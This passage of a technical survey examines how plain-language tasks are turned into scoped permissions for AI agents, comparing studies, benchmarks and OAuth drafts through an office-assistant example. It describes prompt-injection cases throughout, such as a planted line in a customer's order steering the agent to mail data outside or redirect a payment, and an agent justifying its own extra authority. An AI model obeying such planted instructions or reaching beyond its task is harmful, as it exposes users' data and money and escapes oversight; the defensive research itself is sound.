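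After a refusal, the model often continued safely. Depending on the model and the condition, 54 to 100 per cent of second attempts either made a permitted call or made no call, both of which counted as safe. None caused harm. However, Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the user's task was finished.

In a separate test on six AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with scoped permissions. The model completed the user's task in 5 runs with the broad token and 6 with scoped permissions, so scoping didn't noticeably reduce its already poor usefulness.

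The results can't be compared directly with Zhu and Wang's because the models, tasks and definitions of harm differ. Still, they suggest that setting correct limits is harder than enforcing them. An ordinary scope check was enough when the limits were correct, but when a model wrote them, one in five attack or ambiguous trials left an unsafe draft behind.

### Counting calls that never happened

Hagverdiyev also tried the scenarios on two larger hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Neither chose a call outside its task in any of the valid decisions made under attack (253 for Luna and 234 for Muse). Even a broad token would have let through no out-of-task calls here, because neither model chose any. Hagverdiyev therefore draws no conclusion about how well the permissions protect these models.

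The same problem affects any test that counts only successful attacks. A low count may mean that the ceiling is tight, or that the model ignored the planted text and so never tested the ceiling. In the second case, a better attack or a different model could expose a gap that the test missed.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap directly. In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which means changing scheduled payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect payment 6, a Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool. If the agent ignores the planted instruction, ordinary scoring records a completed task and a failed attack, even when the defence would have allowed the redirection.

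Ajar is a program that presents the defence with calls the agent never made. It works through the task's known solution and, before each step, submits a selection of needed and unneeded calls. An unneeded call might read the wrong file, change the wrong payment or use a tool that the task doesn't require. The program then calculates two scores:

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded calls submitted

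sufficiency = needed calls allowed ÷ needed calls submitted

The weights are 1, 3, 9 and 27, increasing with how hard an effect is to undo and whether it reaches other people or their money. Suppose Ajar submitted three unneeded calls during the Dana task: reading another customer's record (1), saving a draft to a stranger (1) and sending a message to a stranger (27). If, of these calls, the ceiling allowed only reading the record, leakage would be 1 ÷ 29, or about 3 per cent, compared with 27 ÷ 29, or about 93 per cent, if it allowed only sending the message.

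Both scores are necessary, since a defence that refuses everything prevents all leakage but is useless. The weights are a judgement. Reading another customer's record gets the lowest weight because it changes nothing, yet it supplies the data for a serious leak if the assistant can also send mail.

Sharma and colleagues used 97 legitimate tasks from AgentDojo to run Ajar on five defences, including AC4A and the Auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Two of the defences had almost the same leakage, less than 0.009 apart, but their task completion rates differed by 37 percentage points. Another kept its leakage low partly by refusing calls that the task was entitled to make. Neither the attack success rate nor the completion rate would have revealed the leakage. The score also changed when a different model made the decisions, and even when the researchers submitted the same calls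 again, so a single measurement isn't enough for a defence that relies on a model.

How long a permission stays open also matters. *CreepScope* (2026) counts the unnecessary capabilities an agent can reach at each step and adds up the counts. The office assistant holds three scopes. If it reads Dana's record, reads her order and saves the draft in three steps that each need one scope, two scopes are unnecessary at each step, for a total of 6. Hiding `mail.send`, which no step needs, reduces the total to 3. Another measure counts what the agent can still reach after the task ends.

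Such a count depends on its units. If we count scopes, `customers.read` is necessary while the assistant looks up Dana, even though that scope also gives access to every other customer's record. Counting individual records would give a much higher figure.

Recording what an agent attempts is still useful. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) counts a blocked command against the agent even though it caused no damage, because the attempt is evidence of how the model behaves. Zhu and Wang's accepted drafts are another kind of evidence, since they record unsafe calls that the gateway let through but did not complete. But they include only calls that the three models happened to propose, so they can't show how much else the certificates would have allowed.

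Measuring open permissions requires a reference for what the task needs. Ajar uses the benchmark's own solution, while allowing for some calls that are reasonable but unnecessary. That solution is only one plan, and Zhou and Zhang warn against tying authorization to a single plan. We can't tell from the employee's sentence whether an assistant that checks the courier's page before replying to Dana is exceeding its task or doing it well.

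## How accurately can a plain-language task be turned into permissions?

Suppose the employee types "deal with Dana's complaint" instead of asking for a draft. Some component has to turn those four words into permissions. It can set the ceiling so high that the assistant has authority the task doesn't need, or so low that the assistant can't finish. One ceiling can have both faults, for example if it allows access to every customer's record but blocks the courier's tracking page.

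When the permission ceiling is too low, the work stops and the employee complains, but excess authority causes no visible trouble until an attack or a mistake uses it. A company that adjusts its system only in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise its ceilings over time.

### Limiting the task or the resources

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish two ways to limit an agent. *Task scoping* specifies which actions or workflows an agent may perform, from "draft a financial report" down to "create a new database entry". *Resource scoping* specifies which information, tools and services it may use or change.

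South and colleagues recommend resource scoping as the foundation, written in a structured language that ordinary software can enforce. A company can usually list its resources and sort them into groups, but many tasks are too open-ended to break down into a set of operations. A limit on resources also works the same way whether the user delegates to an AI agent or a conventional script. Plain language describes tasks more easily, but they don't consider it reliable enough to enforce limits by itself, because the meaning of a term like "sensitive data" depends on context.

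In their example, a user writes that an agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. A language model converts this into a formal policy, and the user reviews it. This user has already thought about permissions. The employee who wants a complaint dealt with hasn't, so the translator has to decide what the limits are before it can write them down. Her sentence leaves a good deal open:

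| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which complaint? | Dana's latest message, about the late order | Everything she has complained about this year |
| What may the assistant read? | The message and the order | Her payments, her earlier orders and the warehouse notes |
| How should the complaint end? | With an apology | With a refund, a replacement or a discount |
| Does the reply go out? | No, the employee gets a draft | Yes, the assistant sends it |
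| Who else may be involved? | Nobody | The courier, who would receive Dana's name and address |
| When is the task over? | When a reply exists | When Dana says she is satisfied |

Resource scoping works well for limiting what the assistant may read, but it is less useful for limiting how the assistant resolves the complaint. Permission to change Dana's order allows both a $5 refund and a full one unless it also limits the amount.

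The employee may have firm views on some of these questions and may never have considered others. Until someone answers them, no single ceiling is correct. Researchers have to settle such questions before they can measure accuracy, and they have done so for three quite different kinds of sentence.

### Rules written by administrators

Organisations often write their access rules as sentences, such as "nurses may read prescriptions but may not change them", and specialists then turn them into code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested whether a language model could do the translation. They used 372 sentences from an existing collection, each annotated there as having a subject, an action and a resource. The model wrote its code in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, which Hagverdiyev also used to check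 permissions.

One method gave the model the sentence and a single prompt asking for code. The other was a pipeline:

1. The model decides whether the sentence is an access rule at all, and splits it if it contains several.
2. It extracts the decision (allow or deny), the subject, the action, the resource, any condition and any purpose.
3. Ordinary software compares these parts with the names that the organisation actually uses.
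4. The model writes the code. A compiler and a style checker send errors back for correction, up to three times, and further checks look for certain dropped conditions.
5. The system generates requests that the code should allow and others that it should refuse, and runs them.

Both methods used the same model, so the difference in results comes from the procedure.

| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
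|---|---|---|
| Sentences attempted, of 372 | 77 | 206 |
| Fully correct, of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Fully correct, of the 77 that both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |

Most of the pipeline's advantage comes from attempting more sentences. It still rejected 166 sentences because it could not find a clear subject, action or resource, although the annotators had found all three. In a system that denies access by default, a rejected sentence grants no permissions, so these failures would block work but wouldn't create excess authority.

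"Fully correct" means the code compiled, satisfied the style checker and passed both kinds of test. The system derives the tests from the parts it extracted in step 2, so if it misreads the sentence at that step, the code and the tests can be wrong in the same way. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure doesn't establish that the code fully matches the original rule's meaning.

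They also describe four failures that recur when a model writes access code directly:

- The sentence prohibits something, but the code sets a general default of "no" and contains no rule that actively denies the action. If another rule allows it, nothing overrides that rule.
- A condition such as "for their team" or "when assigned" disappears.
- A particular person becomes a whole group, so that "the assigned nurse" turns into anyone with the role of nurse.
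- The code has no default at all. A request that matches no rule then gets an undefined answer, which some systems may treat as permission.

All four can leave the ceiling too high, and the code still compiles in each case. In the Dana task, the equivalent of a dropped condition would be translating "read Dana's orders" into permission to read anyone's orders.

The single prompt produced an active denial for only 3 of 8 prohibitions and kept the ownership condition in 2 of 5 rules about people's own records. The pipeline's results were 7 of 8 and 5 of 5. The samples are tiny, and the pipeline includes a check designed to catch missing ownership conditions. It has no such check yet for time conditions, such as "during business hours".

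### Requests to a help desk

People who contact a help desk tend to describe what they need, or just what has gone wrong. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could turn such requests into permissions. Experts devised 50 situations in a fictional university network, and the researchers worded each one in nine ways, making 450 requests. Given a request, one worked example and a description of the network's users, devices and services, the model had to specify who should get access to which service, from which devices, and with what time limits. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

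Of 17 models, two exceeded 95 per cent: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with 96.9 and the largest Qwen3.5 model with 95.8. Seven scored below 60 per cent. The gap between models widened as the requests became vaguer:

| Model | Exact identifiers given | Things named loosely ("our GitLab") | Only a problem described ("GitLab is not working") |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 98.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
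| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% | 78.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0% | 49.3% | 32.0% |

The last column is closest to "deal with Dana's complaint", and a model's score on precise requests is a poor predictor of its score in that column. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

Those results come from a small network with 252 entries. In networks with at least about eight times as many entries, Llama's accuracy dropped below 20 per cent. Adding a search step that first selected the entries relevant to the request raised it to over 80 per cent, and the best result with this step was 98.7 per cent. A company with thousands of customers would probably need a similar search to find the right Dana.

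Models dropped conditions here too. In one request, a lab technician has written programs on his PC and wants to put them on a server. GPT-4.1 answered correctly in 38 of 100 runs, and in 60 it left out the restriction to his PC. When the request asked explicitly for access "from his PC", it was correct in 99. Wessner and colleagues chose this case because at least one of the two best models kept getting it wrong, so it illustrates how a good model fails but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

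Every request in the test had an answer, and none was malicious. In real use, the design relies on the owners of the affected services, who must approve each change, to catch bad requests and wrong translations.

### Tasks for an agent

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) is the study closest to the office example. It uses 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task is labelled with the permissions it needs, chosen from a set of 15 that includes reading a database, sending external email and making web requests. An independent expert who relabelled tasks agreed closely with the original labels.

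Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was given six examples, and with a simple baseline based on word counts.

| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% | 33% |
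| Tasks denied at least one necessary permission | 21% | 11% | 43% |

Both errors can occur in the same task, so the share of tasks given exactly the right permissions is between 56 and 77 per cent for RoBERTa and between 47 and 58 per cent for Haiku.

The classifiers give each permission a confidence score. Raising the score needed for a grant reduces unnecessary grants but also denies more permissions that tasks need. At the strictest setting, 94 per cent of RoBERTa's grants were correct on average across the permissions, but 27 per cent of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should get at least 90 per cent of its grants right by this measure and deny a necessary permission in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks. No setting of either model met both conditions.

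Even so, the classifier removed a lot of unnecessary authority. The full system removed 84.4 per cent of the risk-weighted authority that tasks would have if each were given all 15 permissions, while limits based on the department alone removed 27.9 per cent. But this measure also counts removing permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent.

The permissions themselves are also broad. Reading the database is a single permission, and it accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa's unnecessary grants. Noyan argues that splitting such permissions by the sensitivity of the data would help more than a better classifier. For the Dana task, even the correct permissions in this test would let the agent read every customer's record.

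All the prompts were legitimate, so the study doesn't show how the classifier behaves under attack. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, so the model may have learned what each department usually needs without learning much about tasks in general.

### Why these percentages can't be ranked

| Study | What the model reads | What it produces | What counts as correct |
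|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | An administrator's rule | Executable code | The code passes automated checks and tests |
| Wessner and colleagues | A request for access, or a description of a problem | One structured grant or refusal | An exact match with the expected answer |
| Noyan | A task for an agent | A selection from 15 permissions | A match with the labels, counting excess and missing permissions separately |

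The 50.3 per cent and 96.9 per cent results come from different tests, so they don't show that help-desk requests are easier to translate than administrators' rules. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy count every rejected sentence as a failure, and half of their total depends on that choice. Wessner and colleagues give the model a complete description of the network and ask for only one grant.

Translating a task also requires working out the actions, because a task states a desired result. An administrator's rule already states who may do what, so the translator mainly has to preserve its meaning. "Deal with Dana's complaint" may require several permissions, some of which depend on what the complaint is about. A translator that handles rules about nurses' prescriptions very well could therefore still give the assistant the wrong permissions for Dana's complaint.

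Clear wording mattered in PAuth's tests too, where only tasks in their original wording led to questions for the user.

### Writing a policy for every request

The systems Conseca and Progent write a new policy for each task. They also show how much the translation problem changes when the agent learns new information during the task.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called Conseca. A language model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and whatever context the developer has chosen to trust, such as usernames and email addresses. The model writes a policy with a short reason for each rule, and ordinary software then checks every action against the rules.

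One example in the paper is a request to read unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The policy allows the agent to send mail from the user's own account to company addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting anything. This rule is both too broad and too narrow. It would let the agent email any colleague with "urgent" in the subject, including one who hadn't written to the user. It would also block a reply to an urgent message with the subject "server down".

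Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 office tasks, five times each:

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything allowed except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes allowed | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The attack was an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one planted email and tasks the researchers wrote themselves. They call the results preliminary.

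Conseca fixes its policy before work begins. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, lets the policy change. For Dana's complaint, it might work like this:

1. From the employee's sentence, a language model writes a policy that allows the assistant to read Dana's complaint.
2. The complaint mentions a late order. The model proposes a new policy that also allows reading Dana's orders and saving a draft to her. This adds permissions, so somebody has to approve it.
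3. The assistant finds the late order. The model proposes restricting further reading to that order. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. The order contains the planted line. If the line deceives the model into proposing mail to an outside address, the change needs approval again, and the approver can refuse.

The language model doesn't decide which changes need approval. Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If no such call exists, then:

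calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy

Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark. Both tests simulated a careless user by automatically approving every added permission. The low rates therefore depend on the policies that GPT-4o wrote and revised, not on the approval step. The first policy, without revisions, cut AgentDojo's rate to 2.5 per cent.

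About 6 per cent of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a real approver might have little to do. However, the researchers allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task, so the results show little about whether a model can set tight limits on reading, which is a large part of the problem with `customers.read`.

### One language model limiting another

Conseca and Progent use a language model to limit a language model, which looks circular. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes its policy writer is safe, which undermines the guarantees.

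The arrangement is less circular than it sounds because the translator has a narrower job than the agent. It reads one request and produces a policy that people and software can inspect before the agent acts. It may not need to be as capable as the agent. Noyan's small model performed about as well overall as Claude Haiku, and Noyan argues that a translator can stay small as agents improve because it judges only the request.

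Isolating the translator from untrusted text, as Zhu and Wang do, keeps the planted line from raising the ceiling, but it doesn't make the translator better at interpreting the employee's request. If the translator treats a refund as part of dealing with a complaint, it will permit refunds even without an attack. The agent may well interpret the request the same way, especially if both run on the same model, and then the ceiling won't block the mistaken refund.

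An isolated translator also lacks information. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The translator can't read the email, so it can't determine which actions to allow. The same problem arises with Dana's complaint, because the message that determines what the assistant must do comes from an outsider. The translator can either permit whatever a complaint might plausibly require or permit too little and leave the assistant unable to finish.

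Giving the translator more trusted information would let it write a narrower policy, but it also gives attackers more places to hide instructions. For example, if the translator can see the company's email addresses, it can limit a message to one team instead of the whole company. But Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address could contain hidden instructions, because it can be very long.

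An attacker may also be able to influence the task description, and Noyan warns that the classifier will then grant too much. This could easily happen when a coordinator reads Dana's order and then writes descriptions for other agents. Progent lets its model read untrusted text when it updates a policy, and uses the solver and the approver to protect against the consequences. The approver then has to tell a necessary permission from a malicious one.

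### Templates, questions and formal rules

A company can reduce translation errors in several ways:

| Remedy | How it would handle Dana's complaint | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preapproved templates | The model selects "reply to a complaint" and fills in Dana's name | It selects the wrong template, or none fits |
| Interactive refinement | The system asks whether the assistant may offer a refund, and how much | The employee answers carelessly, or the system doesn't ask |
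| Formal semantics | Software proves that the policy never allows mail to outsiders | The policy is consistent but doesn't match her request |

With templates, specialists write the permissions once and the model only has to choose among them. A wrong choice can still grant too much, but only what one of the templates allows. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest storing policies for common situations, mainly to save time. Noyan found that replacing the classifier's judgement on the external email permission with a fixed list of approved recipients would cut the share of tasks missing a necessary permission from 21 to 18 per cent and raise the average precision of grants from 0.915 to 0.940.

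However, fixed rules can block legitimate work if they aren't detailed enough. Noyan also wrote rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading the database and making web requests. These rules removed nothing when RoBERTa had already narrowed the permissions. Without RoBERTa, they reduced the weighted authority of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent but blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair.

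Of these remedies, only interactive refinement can recover something the employee had in mind but didn't type. It works best when the system asks about a decision she understands, such as the size of a refund, instead of showing her a policy. South and colleagues rely on the user to review and correct the translated policy, but they warn that people may miss subtle errors. Wessner and colleagues instead ask the service's owners, who can judge whether somebody should have access but may not know what that person meant.

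Formal semantics gives every policy an exact meaning, so software such as Progent's solver can prove things about it. A proof can show that one policy is narrower than another, or that no rule permits a certain action. It can't show how a policy compares with the employee's sentence, because the sentence has no exact meaning.

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes access policies for existing software projects from their code, comments and documentation. After automatic repairs, at least 99 per cent of the policies were valid in their formal languages. A second set of models worked out what the policies should decide in particular cases. Policies written in Rego gave the expected decision only 76 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with at least 98 per cent for those in OpenFGA, a language based on relationships between users and objects.

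Those expected decisions can also be wrong. People reviewed 390 of them and confirmed between 91.5 and 96.9 per cent. Mostofa and colleagues add that both sets of models used the same material and may have made the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a policy is correct.

The remedies work better together because they address different errors. For Dana's complaint, a template could allow the assistant to read her record and orders and to save one draft. The assistant would ask the employee before offering money, and the employee's answer would set the limit on the refund. A solver could then confirm that the resulting policy stays within the company's rules. If the complaint needed something that no template covers, the assistant would have to stop and ask, which is inconvenient but safer than guessing.

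## How does an approved task stay attached to the agent's authority while the work goes on?

An access token records what an agent may do and when the token expires, but not which task the agent is working on or whether that task is over. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the result as a credential that "stays secure while the work it authorizes has quietly become unauthorized". Suppose the employee asks the assistant to deal with Dana's complaint, and Dana withdraws it an hour later. The assistant's token still works, and the client can renew it when it expires.

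Zhu and Wang's intent certificate is short-lived, which suits a single draft. Handling a complaint can take weeks, and in that time the assistant may need many tokens, several services and help from other agents. All of these have to stay connected to the task the employee approved.

### A record of the approved task

McGuinness proposes adding a lasting record of the task, called a *Mission*, to OAuth. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Its main example is an agent that checks a company's invoices for the third quarter and corrects the accounts:

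1. The agent's software sends the authorization server a *Mission Intent*. This states the goal ("Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500"), the accounting system that the agent needs, and an end date of 31 December. The server treats all of it as an untrusted proposal.
2. The server derives an *Authority Set*, a list of concrete permissions in the format of Rich Authorization Requests.
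3. The approver, who may be the user or an administrator, logs in and reads the Authority Set. A consent screen that showed only the goal would break the draft's rules, because the permissions determine what the agent can actually do.
4. If the approver agrees, the server calculates one hash of the Mission Intent and another of the Authority Set. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and any change to the data produces a different one.) The server stores both hashes in the Mission and marks the Mission as active.
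5. The agent obtains access tokens under the Mission. Each token contains some or all of the approved permissions, the Mission's identifier, and the hash of the full Authority Set.
6. The accounting system enforces the permissions in the token without having to contact the authorization server. If the token contains a limit that the accounting system can't enforce, it must refuse the request.
7. Whenever the agent asks for another token, the authorization server checks that the Mission is still active. If somebody has revoked the Mission or its end date has passed, the server refuses.

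The draft doesn't specify how the client turns a user's sentence into a Mission Intent. Each server also derives permissions by its own policy, so two servers may derive different permissions from the same request. McGuinness recommends that the client list the permissions it wants and that the server only narrow them. The same list and policy version must then always produce the same result. A server may instead derive permissions from free text, with or without a language model, but then the result may not be repeatable.

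McGuinness also recommends a separate Mission for each task, instead of one broad Mission that accumulates authority. He says Missions add overhead without benefit when a task lasts no longer than its credential. A single draft to Dana probably doesn't need one, but a complaint that takes two weeks might.

### What the hashes prove

The Authority Set in the invoice example contains two permissions. The agent may read invoices issued between 1 July and 30 September 2026, and it may post journal entries of up to $500 each. That looks like a faithful translation of the goal, but it permits more than the goal describes:

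- The goal says "under $500", while a ceiling of $500 appears to allow an entry of exactly $500.
- The limit applies to each entry separately. A hundred entries of $500 would move $50,000, and the draft defines no limit on the total. (An experimental companion draft does.)
- The agent could post an entry that has nothing to do with a third-quarter invoice. The Mission Intent says that each adjustment should refer to an invoice, but only as a success criterion, and the draft forbids servers to use success criteria to limit authority.

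Both hashes would match despite these gaps. They show that nobody has altered the recorded task or permissions since the approval, but they can't show that the permissions fit the task. McGuinness adds that neither hash proves that the approver understood the task or that the server displayed it faithfully. A faulty consent screen could show narrower permissions than the server records, and the hashes would not reveal it. An optional companion draft adds a hash of the disclosure that the server recorded, but that doesn't prove what appeared on the screen.

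To detect a change, an auditor also needs a copy of the hash that whoever made the change couldn't alter. Every signed token under the Mission carries such a copy of the Authority Set's hash. Tokens don't have to carry the Mission Intent's hash, so an auditor checking whether the task was rewritten would need another trustworthy copy. A resource server often can't check the Authority Set's hash, because the token it receives may contain only part of the set.

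### When the Mission ends

Revoking a Mission stops new tokens but doesn't cancel those the agent already has. The tokens in McGuinness's examples last five minutes. If the employee revokes the Mission one minute after the agent receives a token, that token can work for another four minutes. A company can eliminate most of this delay by having its resource servers check the Mission's current state with the authorization server before they act, which requires an extra query. Either way, revocation doesn't undo anything the agent has already done.

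In the basic draft, a Mission can be active, revoked or expired, but there is no state for a finished task. The Mission in the invoice example begins on 15 October and expires on 31 December. If the agent finishes on 22 October and nobody revokes the Mission, the agent can keep obtaining tokens for ten more weeks. A companion draft adds an operation that marks a Mission as complete, but a person or a program still has to decide that the work is done. For Dana's complaint, that could mean deciding whether she is satisfied.

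A Mission's authority can't grow while the Mission is active. If the complaint turns out to need a refund that the Authority Set doesn't include, somebody has to approve a new Mission. The planted line in Dana's order therefore can't add a permission, but it can still influence how the agent uses the ones it has. McGuinness acknowledges that a Mission can't express a rule such as "may read secrets, may write documents, but not write secrets into documents". For this reason, McGuinness considers Missions alone sufficient only for low-risk work, and wants a separate component to check each consequential action.

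### Two other drafts

Agentic JWT, another Internet-Draft, ties a token to a particular agent and to a step in an approved workflow. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.) In *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025), each agent registers a hash of its system prompt, tools and model settings. Client software recalculates the hash whenever the agent requests a token, and the authorization server refuses the request if the two hashes differ.

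The server can also check the agent's progress. In Goswami's example, a software-patching agent must analyse a list of components and produce a plan before it receives a token to apply the patch. If a step needs a person's approval, the server checks that the completed steps include that approval.

The hash would change if somebody gave the office assistant a new tool, but not if the planted line misled the assistant, because reading that line changes neither the system prompt nor the tools. The workflow check is more useful here because a workflow for replying to complaints could require the employee's approval between drafting and sending. However, the client sends the list of completed steps in its own request, so the check is only as reliable as the software that compiles the list. Somebody also has to define the workflow in advance, so the check suits routine complaints better than the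 employee's unplanned requests.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) addresses how an agent proves who it is and how a user delegates authority to it. The draft, published by the IETF as `draft-klrc-aiagent-auth`, describes how to apply or extend existing standards and defines no new protocols. According to McGuinness, it names the agent's mission but leaves out of scope how to translate that mission into permissions. McGuinness wrote the Mission draft to fill this gap.

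None of the three is a standard. Internet-Drafts are valid for six months at most, and the IETF asks readers to cite them only as work in progress.

| Draft | What it connects to the token | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Mission | A record of the approved task and its permissions | Individual draft of 6 July 2026, due to expire on 7 January 2027 |
| Agentic JWT | The agent's configuration and its step in a workflow | Draft of December 2025, with an expiry date of 4 July 2026 |
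| `draft-klrc-aiagent-auth` | The agent's identity and the user who delegated to it | Adopted by an IETF working group, WIMSE, and replaced by `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` |

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced furthest, since a working group has taken it on, but it is also the one that leaves translating the task to others. Engineers haven't settled on one design for that missing part. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a separate design for the AAuth protocol, in which a central authority approves the agent's proposal and the system evaluates every later authorization against that proposal.

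### Remembering what the agent has read

A Mission fixes the agent's authority at the start, but what is safe for the assistant to do next depends on what it has already done. Sending mail is fairly harmless before it has opened any records and risky afterwards. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a system that takes this history into account. It has three limits:

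- The *baseline* is the small amount of authority that the agent always has.
- The *envelope* is the most that its owner lets it request. It is similar to the ceiling discussed so far, but it applies to the agent and not to a single task.
- What Parkinson and colleagues call the *ceiling* is a list of combinations that an agent may never have in one session.

The most important forbidden combination, which is close to Willison's, is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel through which the agent can affect the outside world. The system labels each permission with the properties it brings. It keeps a record of every property the session has had, even after the agent gives up the permission that brought it. The session ends only when the system discards everything in the agent's context.

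In the office, `customers.read` brings both untrusted input and sensitive data, and `mail.send` brings an external channel. If the assistant starts with only `mail.draft`, the task might run as follows:

| What the assistant does | Properties in the session's history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starts work with `mail.draft` | None | Allowed, because it is in the baseline |
| Requests `customers.read` | Untrusted input, sensitive data | Granted, at a cost of 3 units a minute |
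| Gives up `customers.read` after two minutes | Untrusted input, sensitive data | The charge stops at 6 units |
| Follows the planted line and requests `mail.send` | Untrusted input, sensitive data | Refused, because it would complete the forbidden combination |
| Saves the draft to Dana | Untrusted input, sensitive data | Allowed |

A system that checked only the assistant's current permissions would have granted `mail.send`, since the assistant had already given up `customers.read`. But Dana's record was still in the model's context, so the assistant could have copied it into the message.

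The table assumes that a draft in the employee's own mailbox isn't an external channel. Parkinson and colleagues define that property as an "external or state-changing channel", and a strict administrator might decide that saving a draft changes the state of the mail system. The system would then refuse the draft, and the assistant couldn't finish its task. Whether the task can be finished therefore depends as much on how the administrator labels channels as on the rule.

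### The cost of extra authority

The cost in the table comes from a budget that refills over time. In the illustrative settings, read access has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The system multiplies the weight by a factor that increases as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

factor = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden properties already present)

With two of the three properties present, the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 3, so read access costs 3 × 1 = 3 units a minute. If all three are present, the system refuses the request before applying the formula, which would otherwise divide by zero. Repeated requests also raise the price. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all access above its baseline.

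Parkinson and colleagues hope that showing the agent these prices will encourage it to choose less powerful tools and give up permissions early. In their example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build. If it reads the code first and requests write access only when needed, the task costs 93 units. Requesting read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240. Nobody has yet shown that agents respond to such prices, and the researchers call this the central hypothesis to test.

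Parkinson and colleagues also simulated an attack on the coding agent, in which planted text leads it to request access to one private repository (a project's stored code) after another. The budget stopped the agent at eight repositories. The agent also tried to publish the code, but the rule against the forbidden combination blocked this whether or not the agent still had access to the repositories. They chose the settings to make the behaviour visible and warn against treating the simulation as an empirical result.

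The budget does provide a firm limit, whatever the model does:

weighted minutes of extra authority ≤ starting budget + refills + approved top-ups

In the simulation's settings, an agent with a full budget of 600 units, a refill of 5 units a minute and no top-up could have at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 weighted minutes of extra authority in an hour. This limits how long the agent can hold permissions, but not how much damage it can do, since a customer list can leak in seconds. The guarantees hold only if every credential passes through the system and every permission is labeled correctly.

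### When the rule blocks honest work

The session memory is a rough substitute for tracking the data itself. If the assistant sends a routine message and then asks for `customers.read`, the system refuses that request too, even though the message can't contain a record the assistant hadn't yet read.

A bigger problem is that some legitimate tasks need the whole forbidden combination. If the employee asks the assistant to email every customer whose order was delayed this week, the assistant has to read customer records and then send mail. The system would refuse this for the same reason it refuses the planted line. Starting a new session wouldn't help, because the new session would acquire the same properties.

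Parkinson and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The owner can approve an exception for one use, or a trusted process can clean the data and pass it to a separate session. For the late orders, that process might extract only each customer's email address and delivery date, so that neither the planted line nor the full record reaches the session that sends the messages. Extracting set fields resembles the fixed-format answers that could make splitting up the assistant safer, and it has the same drawback.

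### Why the agent can't argue its way to more authority

In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue against raising an agent's ceiling as its needs change during a task, because the agent would be helping to justify its own increase in authority. For example, the assistant could get a higher ceiling by explaining that it now has to contact the courier. If the planted line has convinced the assistant that an outside address belongs to the courier, this explanation will repeat the attacker's request, and the assistant may believe it.

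A good record doesn't solve the problem, because a hundred well-written drafts show that the assistant drafts well but not that it can resist a planted instruction. Zhang and Zhang add that the evidence, such as test results and task histories, often comes from the same session that would benefit from more authority.

They propose fixing the ceiling when the user grants authority and letting the authority in use vary beneath it:

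authority in use = authority the system proposes ∩ ceiling

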